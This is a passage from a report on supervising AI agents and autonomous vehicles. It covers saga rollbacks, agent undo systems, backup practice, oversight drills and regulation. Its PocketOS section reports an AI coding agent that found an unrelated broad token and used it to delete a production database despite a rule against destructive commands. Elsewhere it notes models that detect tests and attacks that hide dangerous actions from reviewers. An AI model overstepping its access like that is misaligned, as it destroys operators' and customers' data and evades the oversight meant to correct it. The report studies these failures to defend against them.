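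Databases also keep a write-ahead log, in which they record each change before making it. After a crash, the database uses the log to finish the transactions that had committed and remove the ones that hadn't. If the operator archives this log, engineers can start from a snapshot and replay the changes up to any later moment. This is called point-in-time recovery, and Railway offers it. If an agent deletes a table at 14:02:58, the engineers can return to 14:02:57 and lose almost nothing from before the deletion. They need to know when the damage began, and both the snapshot and the archived log must survive it. A live duplicate of the database normally copies the deletion within moments, so it can't replace the snapshot and log.

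### A saga, step by step

None of this brings back money from a card company. For work that spans several organizations, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987. A saga is a series of steps T1 to Tn, each of which takes effect immediately and has its own compensating action, C1 to Cn. If step k+1 fails without taking effect, the system runs

**T1, T2, …, Tk, then Ck, …, C2, C1**

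For example, an agent selling a lamp might reserve the stock, charge the card, email the customer and then fail to book the shipping.

```
Order 7731      one lamp, $80, customer 5120; all times UTC

14:05:01  T1 start    reserve one lamp            key 7731-T1
14:05:01  T1 done     reservation R-118           undo: release R-118
14:05:02  T2 start    charge card $80             key 7731-T2
14:05:03  T2 done     payment P-902               undo: refund P-902
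14:05:04  T3 start    email "Your lamp ships today"   key 7731-T3
14:05:04  T3 done     delivered                   undo: none; send correction
14:05:05  T4 start    book shipping               key 7731-T4
14:05:06  T4 failed   carrier does not serve this address; nothing booked

14:05:06  ROLLBACK    C3, C2, C1
14:05:07  C3 start    email "We can't ship your lamp"   key 7731-C3
14:05:07  C3 done     delivered
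14:05:08  C2 start    refund P-902, $80           key 7731-C2
14:05:38  C2 unknown  no reply after 30 seconds
14:05:39  C2 retry    refund P-902, $80           key 7731-C2
14:05:40  C2 done     refunded at 14:05:08; no second refund made
14:05:41  C1 start    release R-118               key 7731-C1
14:05:41  C1 done     lamp back on sale
14:05:42  CLOSED      remaining effect: first email reached the customer
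```

The order of the compensations matters. If the system released the lamp first and the refund then failed, the shop could sell the lamp to somebody else while still holding the first customer's money. If the refund comes first, the worst outcome is that the lamp stays reserved unnecessarily. The correction goes out before the refund, so it shouldn't tell the customer that the money is on its way.

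C3 is a second email, and the first one stays in the customer's inbox. The customer may have read it and canceled an order at another shop. The system could have avoided this problem by first reserving the lamp, then placing a hold on the card, booking the shipping, taking the payment and sending the email last. When shipping failed, the system would only have had to release the hold and the lamp.

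Compensating actions must be idempotent, meaning that repeating one has no further effect. The payment provider made the refund at 14:05:08, but its reply got lost. The system couldn't tell whether the refund had happened, so it had to try again. Because both requests carried the same key, the provider recognized the second as a repeat. Without the key, the customer could have received $160. For stock, "release reservation R-118" is safe to repeat, but "add one lamp" gives the wrong count if it runs twice, and "set the stock to 12" can overwrite a sale made in the meantime.

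Lost replies can also affect the original steps. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of 36 workflows and 36 faults for testing how agents recover, includes a case where a payment service charges a card but the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent assumes the charge failed, it may charge the card again, or skip the refund when the order falls through. Where a service doesn't accept keys, the system has to look up what happened before it retries, as *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes. Until it knows, the log should list the charge as unknown rather than done or failed.

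Compensations can also fail permanently, for instance because the customer has closed the card account. If each one works 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, a 20-step rollback completes only about 82 percent of the time. The escalation ladder therefore needs to cover sagas with failed compensations, so that a person receives the log and finishes the remaining steps by hand.

### Undo systems built for agents

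A programmer building an ordinary web shop knows the steps beforehand and can write a compensation for each, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Researchers have therefore put the undo machinery in a layer around the agent, so that recovery doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning during a failure.

**Robust Agent Compensation** (RAC) records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the failure looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally reverses everything the agent has done, starting with the most recent action. This requires knowing which tool reverses which, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Developers can supply these pairs, or RAC uses a language model to infer them, as it did in most of the tests.

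On simulated customer-service tasks, an ordinary agent succeeded in 82 percent of airline cases and 45 percent of telecom cases, compared with 97 and 99 percent for the same kind of agent with RAC. A case also counted as a success if the agent declined the task and left no side effects. This is why SagaLLM, an older system that plans its compensations in advance, scored 100 percent on telecom while completing only 2 percent of the tasks. RAC completed 99 percent of them.

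The hardest test was a "grand rollback", in which the agent books flights for three people and the third booking always fails. RAC canceled the first two bookings correctly in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and the ordinary agents in none. When Perera and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger reasoning model, every system, including RAC, failed all three runs. They suspect hallucination in cases where the stronger model did worse. They do not report running this test with pairs written by a developer, which could have shown whether the model's choice of compensations caused the failures. Three runs are too few to rank the systems.

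RAC treats a tool with no known compensation as having no side effects. This default is convenient for a command that prints text but dangerous for one that sends an email. An operator who adopts the design should reverse the default for any tool that can change something outside the agent, and require a person to classify the tool first.

Atomix, by Mohammadi and colleagues, sorts actions by class before anything runs. In one stress test, they made 30 percent of tool calls fail in various ways, a rate not meant to be realistic. Atomix finished 57 percent of retail tasks without leftover effects, while most alternatives finished between 0 and 7 percent. One alternative, which saves the agent's progress at checkpoints and replays the work from there, did about as well, at 53 percent.

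The two differed more on irreversible actions. In 500 trials, an agent prepared an email that should not go out because the task later failed or the system abandoned it.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Saga | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

The saga did badly because it sends first and compensates later. Replay did badly because returning an agent to a checkpoint doesn't undo its effects on the world, so the agent can send the same email again. For this reason, ACRFence, a system listed in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), keeps a separate log of irreversible effects. The last row matters most to an operator because one wrong label removed most of the protection. Two other methods that hold emails back also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool.

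Atomix also relies on every action passing through its adapters, the small programs that sit between the agent and its tools. It doesn't evaluate content, so a well-formed email to the wrong customer would go out unless the operator had added a check.

**Agentic Transaction Processing.** *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) focuses on what the system accepts in the first place. It treats everything a model produces as a proposal, which a fixed program accepts or rejects according to written rules. In its example, a model reschedules a family's Thanksgiving after a flight delay but leaves out picking up Grandma. An ordinary database would store the new schedule because it is valid as a document. The fixed program rejects it because the rules don't allow an accepted commitment to disappear silently.

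Two of their rules would be useful in any undo system. A compensation must not remove something that other work depends on, so the system can't cancel a reservation while a shipped item still relies on it. A repair must not remove the evidence of the fault it is meant to fix. Otherwise, the easiest way for an agent to "repair" a failing test would be to delete it.

The program rejected every violation in the benchmarks and reduced throughput by 5.2 to 6.6 percent. In two small pilots, four language models submitted 80 proposals, and none of the accepted ones broke a rule. It accepted 24 of the 40 proposals submitted in the middle of a task. A program that checks fixed rules should enforce them every time, so these results are less impressive than they sound. Chang and Geng acknowledge that they do not claim the system can detect hazards that the rules omit. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes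 a similar standard, under which an agent's work becomes final only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves all "semantic invariants", which are rules that someone still has to write about what the data must mean.

**STRATUS.** The cloud-repair system from the start of this section tries a fix, measures the result and undoes the fix if it made things worse. It scores the state of the cloud as

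**severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines**

where the weights w reflect how much each problem matters. Before each attempt of up to 20 commands, STRATUS saves the current state. If severity is higher afterwards, it works back through a stack of its own commands and reverses them, starting with the latest. In one illustration, a bad update raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15. Only one agent at a time may change anything, because otherwise an undo could erase another agent's work.

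STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems, compared with 3 when it could retry but not undo and 2 when it had a single attempt. Failed repairs apparently left the system in a state that later attempts couldn't fix. The test was small and used GPT-4o, which is long out of date, but the comparison supports undoing a failed fix before trying another. STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems on a second benchmark. This is weaker evidence about real repairs, because in eight problems STRATUS benefited from simulated faults that disappeared on a restart. STRATUS's guarantee also assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly, which Chen and colleagues admit is hard when outside systems are involved.

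Every one of these systems depends on something to register that an action was wrong. The sample deletion from the section on records is a hard case, because the tool reported success and nobody noticed that 1,904 orders had gone too. The designs suggest the following outcomes:

| System | What triggers a refusal or an undo | What would happen to the orders |
|---|---|---|
| RAC | An error, a timeout or a check that the user has written | No error, so no rollback |
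| Atomix | A failed or abandoned task, outdated data or a check that the user has written | The deletion becomes final |
| Agentic Transaction Processing | A proposal that breaks a written rule | Rejected only if a rule protects customers with orders |
| STRATUS | A rise in measured severity | No alert and no unhealthy machine, so the deletion stands |

A rule that counts linked records before and after each deletion would help in all four cases. Without one, recovery depends on someone noticing the loss before the restore point expires. In the sample log, it expires on January 2, so an accountant who finds the orders missing on December 31 has two days to restore them.

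Most of the evidence for these methods comes from test environments. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, found only one study of agent applications in production.

### The PocketOS deletion

The best-documented real case is PocketOS, whose database an agent deleted in nine seconds on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. PocketOS's founder described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when a credential didn't work. It looked for another and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted the deletion of storage volumes, and the agent used it to delete the volume that held the live database.

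The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That is consistent with the other facts, but an agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence. Its instructions included a rule against destructive commands, which it also quoted afterwards, but nothing outside the model enforced that rule.

Press reports disagree about the backups, largely because Crane wrote about a day after the deletion and Railway gave its account after the recovery.

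| Question | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| What could the token do? | Anything; Railway had no narrower tokens | Anything in the account; narrower tokens existed, but the setup didn't make the choice obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | They were on the same volume and went with it | The deletion made them look unavailable; Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site |
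| What could Railway or PocketOS recover? | A backup three months old | The whole database |

Both accounts of the backups can be true. Crane relied on Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and he couldn't see the copies at the other site. Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's April 27 message that Railway had recovered the data, and Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both companies confirmed the recovery. Railway doesn't specify which copy it used.

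The recovery came too late for customers who arrived that Saturday to collect rental cars and found that the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he wrote about the incident, he had been waiting roughly 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible, which is where the "30 hours" in many reports comes from. By then PocketOS was running again on the old backup, with three months of data missing.

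This kind of accident can happen without an AI agent. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, describes how a customer deleted the wrong volume on April 13, eleven days earlier. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

### Credentials, backups and restores

The two accounts agree on enough to support some practical rules. The first is to give each task its own credential, like the maintenance agent's restart-only token. But apart from logins for third-party apps, the token types Railway describes limit where a token works, not which operations it can perform. A company that can't limit a token's operations should keep broad tokens off any machine where an agent runs, since an agent can usually read any file its user can.

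Backups have to be out of reach of any credential that can delete the live data. An operator can check this by listing everything that one stolen or misused token could delete. If the list includes the live data and every recent backup, the company effectively has one copy. The operator should also check what would be lost if the cloud provider deleted the company's data or blocked its account. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a fund with $124 billion under management that would have lost everything it stored with Google Cloud if it hadn't kept a backup with another company. Its copies in several Google regions didn't help. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took the company offline.

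Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, is useful alongside a backup but can't replace one. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, the delay has already expired. The delay should therefore outlast the longest period when nobody is watching, which for many companies is a holiday weekend.

It also covers only one kind of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes a later accident in which a command emptied the database but left the volume in place. A forum reply said Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. The customer objected that Railway had advertised its disaster backups as covering everyone. Whoever was right, customers should learn a backup's terms of use before they rely on it.

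The last rule is to test the restore. mycal2 had backups, but each restored volume failed to connect to the database and then disappeared (*Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*). Railway's staff eventually recovered the data another way and admitted that the normal restore "was never going to work". A company that discovers such a fault in a rehearsal has time to fix it before it needs the backup.

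A useful rehearsal restores the data into a separate environment, starts the application on it and compares a few values with the live system, such as the number of customers and the latest order. It should measure how old the restored data is and how long the restore took. Crane had neither measurement for Railway's offsite copies because he didn't know he could use them.

### What a restore leaves behind

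Even a perfect restore can destroy good work. Imagine a shop that takes 100 orders an hour. At 10 a.m. an agent wrongly cancels 300 old orders, and the staff notice at 4 p.m. They have three options:

| Method | Legitimate orders lost | What the staff need |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the midnight snapshot | 1,600 | A snapshot |
| Return to just before 10 a.m. | 600 | A snapshot, the archived log and the time of the error |
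| Copy the 300 orders back from a restored copy | None | A list of the affected orders and of anything based on them |

The third option is usually best, but it takes the most work. Some of the 300 customers may already have received refunds, and changing their orders back to "active" would ship them free goods. The audit trail makes this repair possible because it lists what the agent changed and what happened afterwards. PocketOS probably faced a harder version of the problem, because any bookings its customers entered over the weekend went into the old copy, and somebody had to merge them with the database that Railway recovered.

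People outside the company also act on what a system has told them. The customer who read "Your lamp ships today" may have stayed home to receive it, and another customer may have bought a lamp elsewhere while the agent held the last one. A refund or an apology doesn't reverse those decisions. People make more of them the longer an error goes uncorrected, so finding errors quickly is valuable even when the data is easy to restore.

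An operator can't undo a disclosure or an injury. If an agent sends a patient's file to a stranger, the operator can ask the stranger to delete it, but can't find every copy or make the stranger forget it. A leaked password is a partial exception because the operator can change it, but someone may already have used it to take something else. After a disclosure or an injury, the operator can only tell the people affected, help them and prevent a repeat.

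## Test the arrangement and judge whether it is adequate

An operator that can stop a system and undo some of the damage still needs to know how much harm gets through. It can estimate how often each step of supervision works and check those estimates with drills.

### The chain from alert to repair

A supervisor prevents harm only if an alert goes off, the supervisor sees it in time, judges it rightly, and the stop works. Here is what happens to 1,000 harmful events if each step works at a rate that sounds respectable (the rates are invented):

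| Step | Works | Events still on course to be prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alert | 95% | 950 |
| The supervisor sees it in time | 90% | 855 |
| The supervisor judges it rightly | 80% | 684 |
| The stop works | 95% | 650 |

Of the original 1,000 events, about 65 percent are prevented and 350 get through. If rollback repairs 70 percent of those 350, 105 remain, or about 10 percent of the original total.

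Of three possible improvements to the chain, raising the repair rate from 70 to 80 percent would help most. It would cut the 105 to 70 and may only require more frequent snapshots. Improving judgment to 90 percent would cut the 105 to 81, and a better monitor that catches 99 percent of events would cut it to 97.

That last option does not help with harm that cannot be repaired, such as an injury or a leaked medical file. For those events the repair rate is zero and 35 percent get through, so an operator should do this calculation separately for each kind of harm.

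Whether 10 percent is acceptable depends on the number of harmful events and how bad each one is. If the maintenance agent attempts 20 harmful changes a year, about two get through, and at $5,000 each the company loses roughly $10,000. Many companies would accept that loss, but few hospitals would accept two unrepaired errors a year in their medication records.

### When links fail together

If an operator measures each link on quiet days and multiplies the results, the estimate applies only to quiet days. The links aren't independent, because a subtle fault is harder both for a monitor to detect and for a person to judge, and because one failure can break several links at once. For example, if the network goes down, alerts don't reach the supervisor, the stop command doesn't reach the machine, and engineers can't log in to the backups.

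Facebook had a failure like this on October 4, 2021, when its services went offline for about six hours. According to the company, a maintenance command accidentally cut the connections between its data centers. A program that audits such commands should have blocked it but had a bug. The outage then disabled many of the internal tools engineers would have used to fix it, so the company had to send people to the data centers. Facebook had rehearsed large failures for years, but it had never rehearsed losing the entire network that connects its data centers.

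Coinciding failures matter most when they affect both supervision and rollback, because rollback is there to repair what supervision misses. They matter less within the first four links, since an alert that nobody sees is lost whether or not the stop works. In the example, supervision fails for 35 percent of events and rollback for 30 percent. If these failures are independent, both happen in 10.5 percent of events. If rollback fails only in events that supervision has also missed, 30 percent of events end in lasting harm, nearly three times as many, although neither failure rate has changed.

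The PocketOS deletion came close to this. It was too fast for a supervisor, and the same command made the backups look unavailable.

A simple way to look for common causes is to list what each link depends on. For the maintenance agent, the list might look like this:

| Link | Depends on |
|---|---|
| Alert | Gateway, company network |
| Seen in time | Paging service, phone network, an engineer who is awake |
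| Judged rightly | Login service, company network, logs |
| Stop | Login service, gateway |
| Rollback | Login service, cloud provider |

The login service appears three times, so if it fails, the engineer can receive the page but can't investigate, stop the agent or restore the data. An emergency account that doesn't use the login service would remove that common cause of failure. A robotaxi gets similar protection from a fallback maneuver that it can start without a connection.

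### Drills for each link

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check human oversight. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can run an experiment in which supervisors monitor the system for a set time, and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Checklists take few resources, but an auditor using one can approve oversight that doesn't work. Experiments need people trained in psychology or user studies, and the results may not apply in another workplace.

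Drills are a practical middle course, because an operator can run them with its own staff and systems.

| What to measure | Drill | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Plant faults of known kinds | Share detected, and how soon |
| Timely attention | Send a surge of requests | Longest waits and abandoned requests |
| Judgment | Plant cases with known answers during the surge | Wrong approvals and wrong refusals, separately |
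| Stopping | Cut the connection; order a stop in the middle of a task | Time until the last process or vehicle has stopped |
| Rollback | Restore the data against the clock | Hours taken, and how much work is missing |
| Records | Have outsiders reconstruct a staged incident | Which questions they answer correctly |

Planted faults should include some that the monitor's designers didn't choose, since designers tend to test for the failures they had in mind. Some should imitate deliberate attacks. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire out reviewers or to hide a dangerous action behind a harmless-looking summary.

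**Surge drills** test judgment as well as waiting times, because people who answer quickly under pressure may answer badly. A robotaxi company could replay the requests from a past blackout to some of its staff at two or three times the normal rate, while the rest handle the real cars. If the company looks only at the average wait, it could miss a single car blocking an ambulance.

**Loss-of-connection tests** are safest on a closed track or in a copy of the software system. The operator disconnects a moving car, checks that it reaches its fallback state, and measures how long the control room staff take to notice. With the maintenance agent, engineers would cut the link between the gateway and the paging service while a deletion is waiting for approval. The deletion should stay blocked. If the gateway treats the missing answer as approval, it has a serious fault.

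Timed restores should start from what would be available in a real emergency. Someone who didn't write the instructions should do the restore without the usual login service, and at least some drills should take place at night.

**Reconstruction by outsiders** tests the audit trail. The operator stages an incident and gives the records to people who weren't involved, who try to work out what happened. With the sample deletion log, the test would be whether they could tell that 1,904 orders disappeared along with the customers, and what the engineer saw before approving. A staged incident is better than a real one because the operator knows exactly what happened and can check their answers, whereas nobody has a complete account of a real incident.

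An operator should also run some drills through the whole chain. It could fill a decoy table with invented customer records, have a program try to delete the table, and see whether anyone stops the deletion or restores the data. This catches failures in the handovers between steps, such as an alert that goes to an engineer who has left the company.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a company wants to show that its supervisors detect at least 90 percent of planted faults. Five successes in five trials sound good, but supervisors who detect only 80 percent would manage that about a third of the time. With no misses allowed, the number of trials n has to satisfy

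**pⁿ ≤ 1 − C**

where p is the detection rate to demonstrate and C is the required confidence. For 90 percent detection and 95 percent confidence, 28 trials are just too few, because 0.9²⁸ is 5.2 percent. With 29 trials the figure is 4.7 percent, so the company needs 29 successes in 29 trials.

| Detection rate to show, with 95% confidence | Trials with no miss | Trials with one miss |
|---|---|---|
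| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Before testing, the company has to choose the number of trials and the number of misses it will allow. If it instead keeps testing until it gets 29 successes in a row, almost any supervisor will eventually pass.

Even supervisors with a true detection rate of 95 percent would pass the 29-trial test only 23 percent of the time, so a failure doesn't show that the rate is below 90 percent. A company that expects a few misses should plan a larger test that allows for them.

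The trials also have to cover different faults, people and shifts. Repeating one fault 29 times shows little about other faults, and running all 29 trials with one engineer on one morning shows little about how the night shift would perform.

Testing each link separately takes many more trials than testing the whole chain. If each of the four links passes 29 trials out of 29, the company has run 116 trials without a failure, but it has shown only that each link works at least about 90 percent of the time. Four rates of 90 percent multiply to 66 percent for the whole chain. If 29 drills of the whole chain all succeed, they show that the chain itself works at least about 90 percent of the time. When a full drill fails, the company still needs to test single links to find which one broke.

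### Measures that mislead

Operators often report numbers that are easier to collect than these, and some of them improve when supervision gets worse.

**The number of approvals** is a poor measure of supervision. A company may report that people reviewed 4,000 of its agent's actions last month. That figure counts clicks, and it doesn't show how many of those actions were harmful or how many of the harmful ones reviewers refused. It also goes up if the agent asks more unnecessary questions. A better measure is the share of planted bad actions that reviewers refuse.

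Counting interventions per mile can make a badly supervised car look better than a well supervised one. For years, California required companies to report how often their test drivers took over from the software, and the press ranked companies by the results. Suppose a car makes ten dangerous mistakes in 10,000 miles. An attentive test driver intervenes nine times, or once every 1,100 miles. A driver who is looking at a phone intervenes three times, or once every 3,300 miles, so the car appears three times as good. A company can also improve its figure by driving on easier roads. According to The Robot Report, the state's new reporting rules focus instead on system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking. These figures are harder to reduce by not paying attention.

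Langer, Lazar and Baum give the presence of a stop button as an example of what a checklist might contain. Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected the faulty router at any time, but had no clear guidance on when to do so. An auditor should also ask how much time passes between the first sign of trouble and a complete stop, and when somebody last measured it.

A certificate or checklist can record that supervisors have been told about automation bias, but in the cockpit experiment by Skitka and colleagues, crews trained about this bias were just as likely as untrained crews to miss events that the automation failed to report.

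### What the law requires

Four sets of rules show how far lawmakers have got with supervision:

| Law | When it applies | What it requires of supervision |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring; August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products | Automatic logs; people able to understand, override and stop the system |
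| German Road Traffic Act | Since 2021 | A technical supervisor for every driverless vehicle |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024; full implementation planned for late 2027 | A licensed operator that deals with problems during journeys |
| California's driverless rules | Adopted in April 2026; emergency provisions since July 1, 2026 | Qualified remote staff; fast answers to emergency services |

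**The EU AI Act.** The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. For other systems, it doesn't explicitly require a record of what the supervisor saw or answered.

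The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that supervisors be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must suspend the system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, which would have covered the three months before Australia learned of the Medicare breach.

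None of these articles specifies how often supervisors must succeed, how quickly they must respond or how many systems one person may watch. Standards may fill part of this gap. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has sections on reaction time, overload, reversal and cases where a person can't intervene in real time. Its contents list shows less than a page on testing for automation bias, which leaves little room for a test procedure. Public comment on the draft ran until October 7, 2026, according to DIN. Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) noted that two logging standards were also unfinished in June.

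The Act's oversight article also does not cover every autonomous system. The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, which are supposed to take the Act's requirements into account, and the 2026 regulation treats machinery in a similar way. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most software agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. The oversight article would therefore not directly cover this report's robotaxi, and would cover the maintenance agent only if it were used for something on the high-risk list, such as a safety function in critical infrastructure.

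**Germany.** Under the act, a person called the technical supervisor can switch off a vehicle's driving function and approve maneuvers that the vehicle proposes. If the radio connection fails, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The vehicle's keeper must store data, including the network delay, whenever the supervisor intervenes and after accidents and near misses. This requirement is unusually specific about the connection, and the delay record would help an investigator decide whether a late answer was the supervisor's fault. But the act doesn't limit the number of vehicles per supervisor, set a response time in seconds, or require anyone to measure how often supervisors approve a bad maneuver.

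Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, safety principles must aim for driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. When nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving, a licensed operator has to detect problems and respond to them. Companies can commit a crime by giving false safety information or withholding it. The act leaves most of the operator's duties to later regulations. Its main safety standard covers driving, so a fleet could meet it on average even if its control room failed in every blackout.

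California's new rules set qualifications and training for remote staff. They give a company 30 seconds to answer emergency officials and two minutes to direct its fleet out of an area that officials have closed. The two-minute limit covers only giving the direction, so a company doesn't break it if a car then sits in a jam for 20 minutes. The rules set no deadline for remote assistants' answers and no test of whether those answers are right.

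Companies must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase of testing an ordinary car, as Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. A fault that never appears in those 50,000 miles could still plausibly occur once every 17,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would encounter it about 120 times a week. Remote staff get almost no practice with such a rare fault during testing, so they have to practice in drills.

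### The dispute over oversight mandates

Some critics think that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. In his view, the requirement then makes a flawed system look acceptable, because a human is supposedly there to catch its errors. He argued that it also shifts blame from the agency that bought the system and the company that built it to the person overseeing it.

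The Uber crash in Tempe shows how blame shifts to the operator. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, which had cut the crew from two people to one and turned off the car's emergency braking. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved part of the blame because she had been streaming a show, but it was predictable from decades of research that some operators would stop watching.

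Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues respond to the same problem by requiring that a supervisor have knowledge, power and fitting intentions, conditions that Langer and colleagues summarize. Sterz's group argues that meeting these conditions is equivalent to being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. If they are right, the conditions also limit whom one can fairly blame. An engineer who had nine seconds to stop a deletion and received no alert lacked both the power and the knowledge that responsibility requires.

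These conditions answer Green's objection only if somebody checks them. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and a company can always argue afterwards that its form of oversight was the best available. The drills described above can measure a supervisor's knowledge and power, at least roughly. Intentions are harder to measure, but an auditor can check whether the employer penalizes people for stopping the system.

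The two positions differ most when nobody has evidence either way. Green would keep the algorithm out until the agency produces some. That is a sensible default for decisions about bail or welfare benefits, where a mistake can ruin the life of someone who never chose the system. It fits less well where the system might be safer than people even without effective supervision, as with a robotaxi's collision avoidance. In such cases, the lack of working oversight is a reason to demand more evidence about the machine itself, and keeping the old arrangement could also lead to deaths.

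Oversight can have purposes besides catching errors. At the 2025 seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed accountability and human autonomy among them. Someone who is refused a loan may want a person to hear their objection, even if that person rarely changes the result. But Lauber-Rönsberg notes that oversight under the AI Act aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it is fair to judge such oversight by how much harm it prevents.

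### Stop switches, rollback and agents

The dispute is sharper for software agents. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the AI Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. A stop switch is most useful when somebody is watching the system, but companies buy agents so that nobody has to watch them.

The Singapore Consensus, a 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, treats this as an engineering problem. It calls for stop and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with them, and a range of responses from slowing the agent to terminating it. It would also make whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects. PocketOS couldn't fully recover its own database, for example, but its hosting company could.

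The evidence that such recovery works is still limited. Zhu and Cai find that researchers have documented much more thoroughly what agents can do than whether anyone can verify their work or recover from their mistakes. They also find that researchers often test recovery in settings they can reset, which isn't possible with a real customer database. An operator should therefore get the rollback figure in the chain by restoring its own data, rather than use the 70 percent that a published system achieved.

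### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

The Singapore Consensus proposes that an agent's autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default". An agent starts with strict approval requirements, and the operator relaxes them as the agent demonstrates reliability. This is better than fixing the level of autonomy at launch, but how well it works depends largely on what the operator measures.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the maintenance agent makes 299 changes and none causes harm, its operator can be 95 percent confident that the rate of harmful changes is below 1 percent. At 10,000 changes a day, that could still mean up to 100 harmful changes daily. The record also covers only the kinds of change the agent has made, so 299 safe restarts don't justify letting it delete customer records.

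Relaxing the requirements also removes the source of the evidence. Once people stop reviewing restarts, they stop counting bad ones, so the agent's record looks perfect. The operator should keep checking a random sample, say one restart in 20, for as long as the agent runs.

An agent may also change after it has earned its freedom. A new model version should have to earn that freedom again for anything that could do serious harm. Even without an update, an agent that learns from its work can get worse. Bengio and colleagues cite research from Shanghai AI Lab in which stored memories of particular incidents weakened an agent's safe behavior. They also note that some models can detect when they are being tested, so good behavior in a drill is weaker evidence than good behavior in ordinary work.

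Zhu and Cai would also assess the arrangement around an agent before giving it more autonomy. They would require evidence that the agent's authority has limits, that somebody can detect its failures, and that recovery is safe. This matters because supervisors pay less attention when an agent is reliable. If an agent fails half as often but its supervisors become twice as likely to miss each failure, the missed failures do as much harm as before.

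For the maintenance agent, a workable rule would be to drop the approval step for one type of change at a time, once 299 reviewed changes have caused no harm, all 29 planted faults have been caught, and a restore has succeeded within the past month. The approval step would return the same day if a change caused harm or a restore failed.
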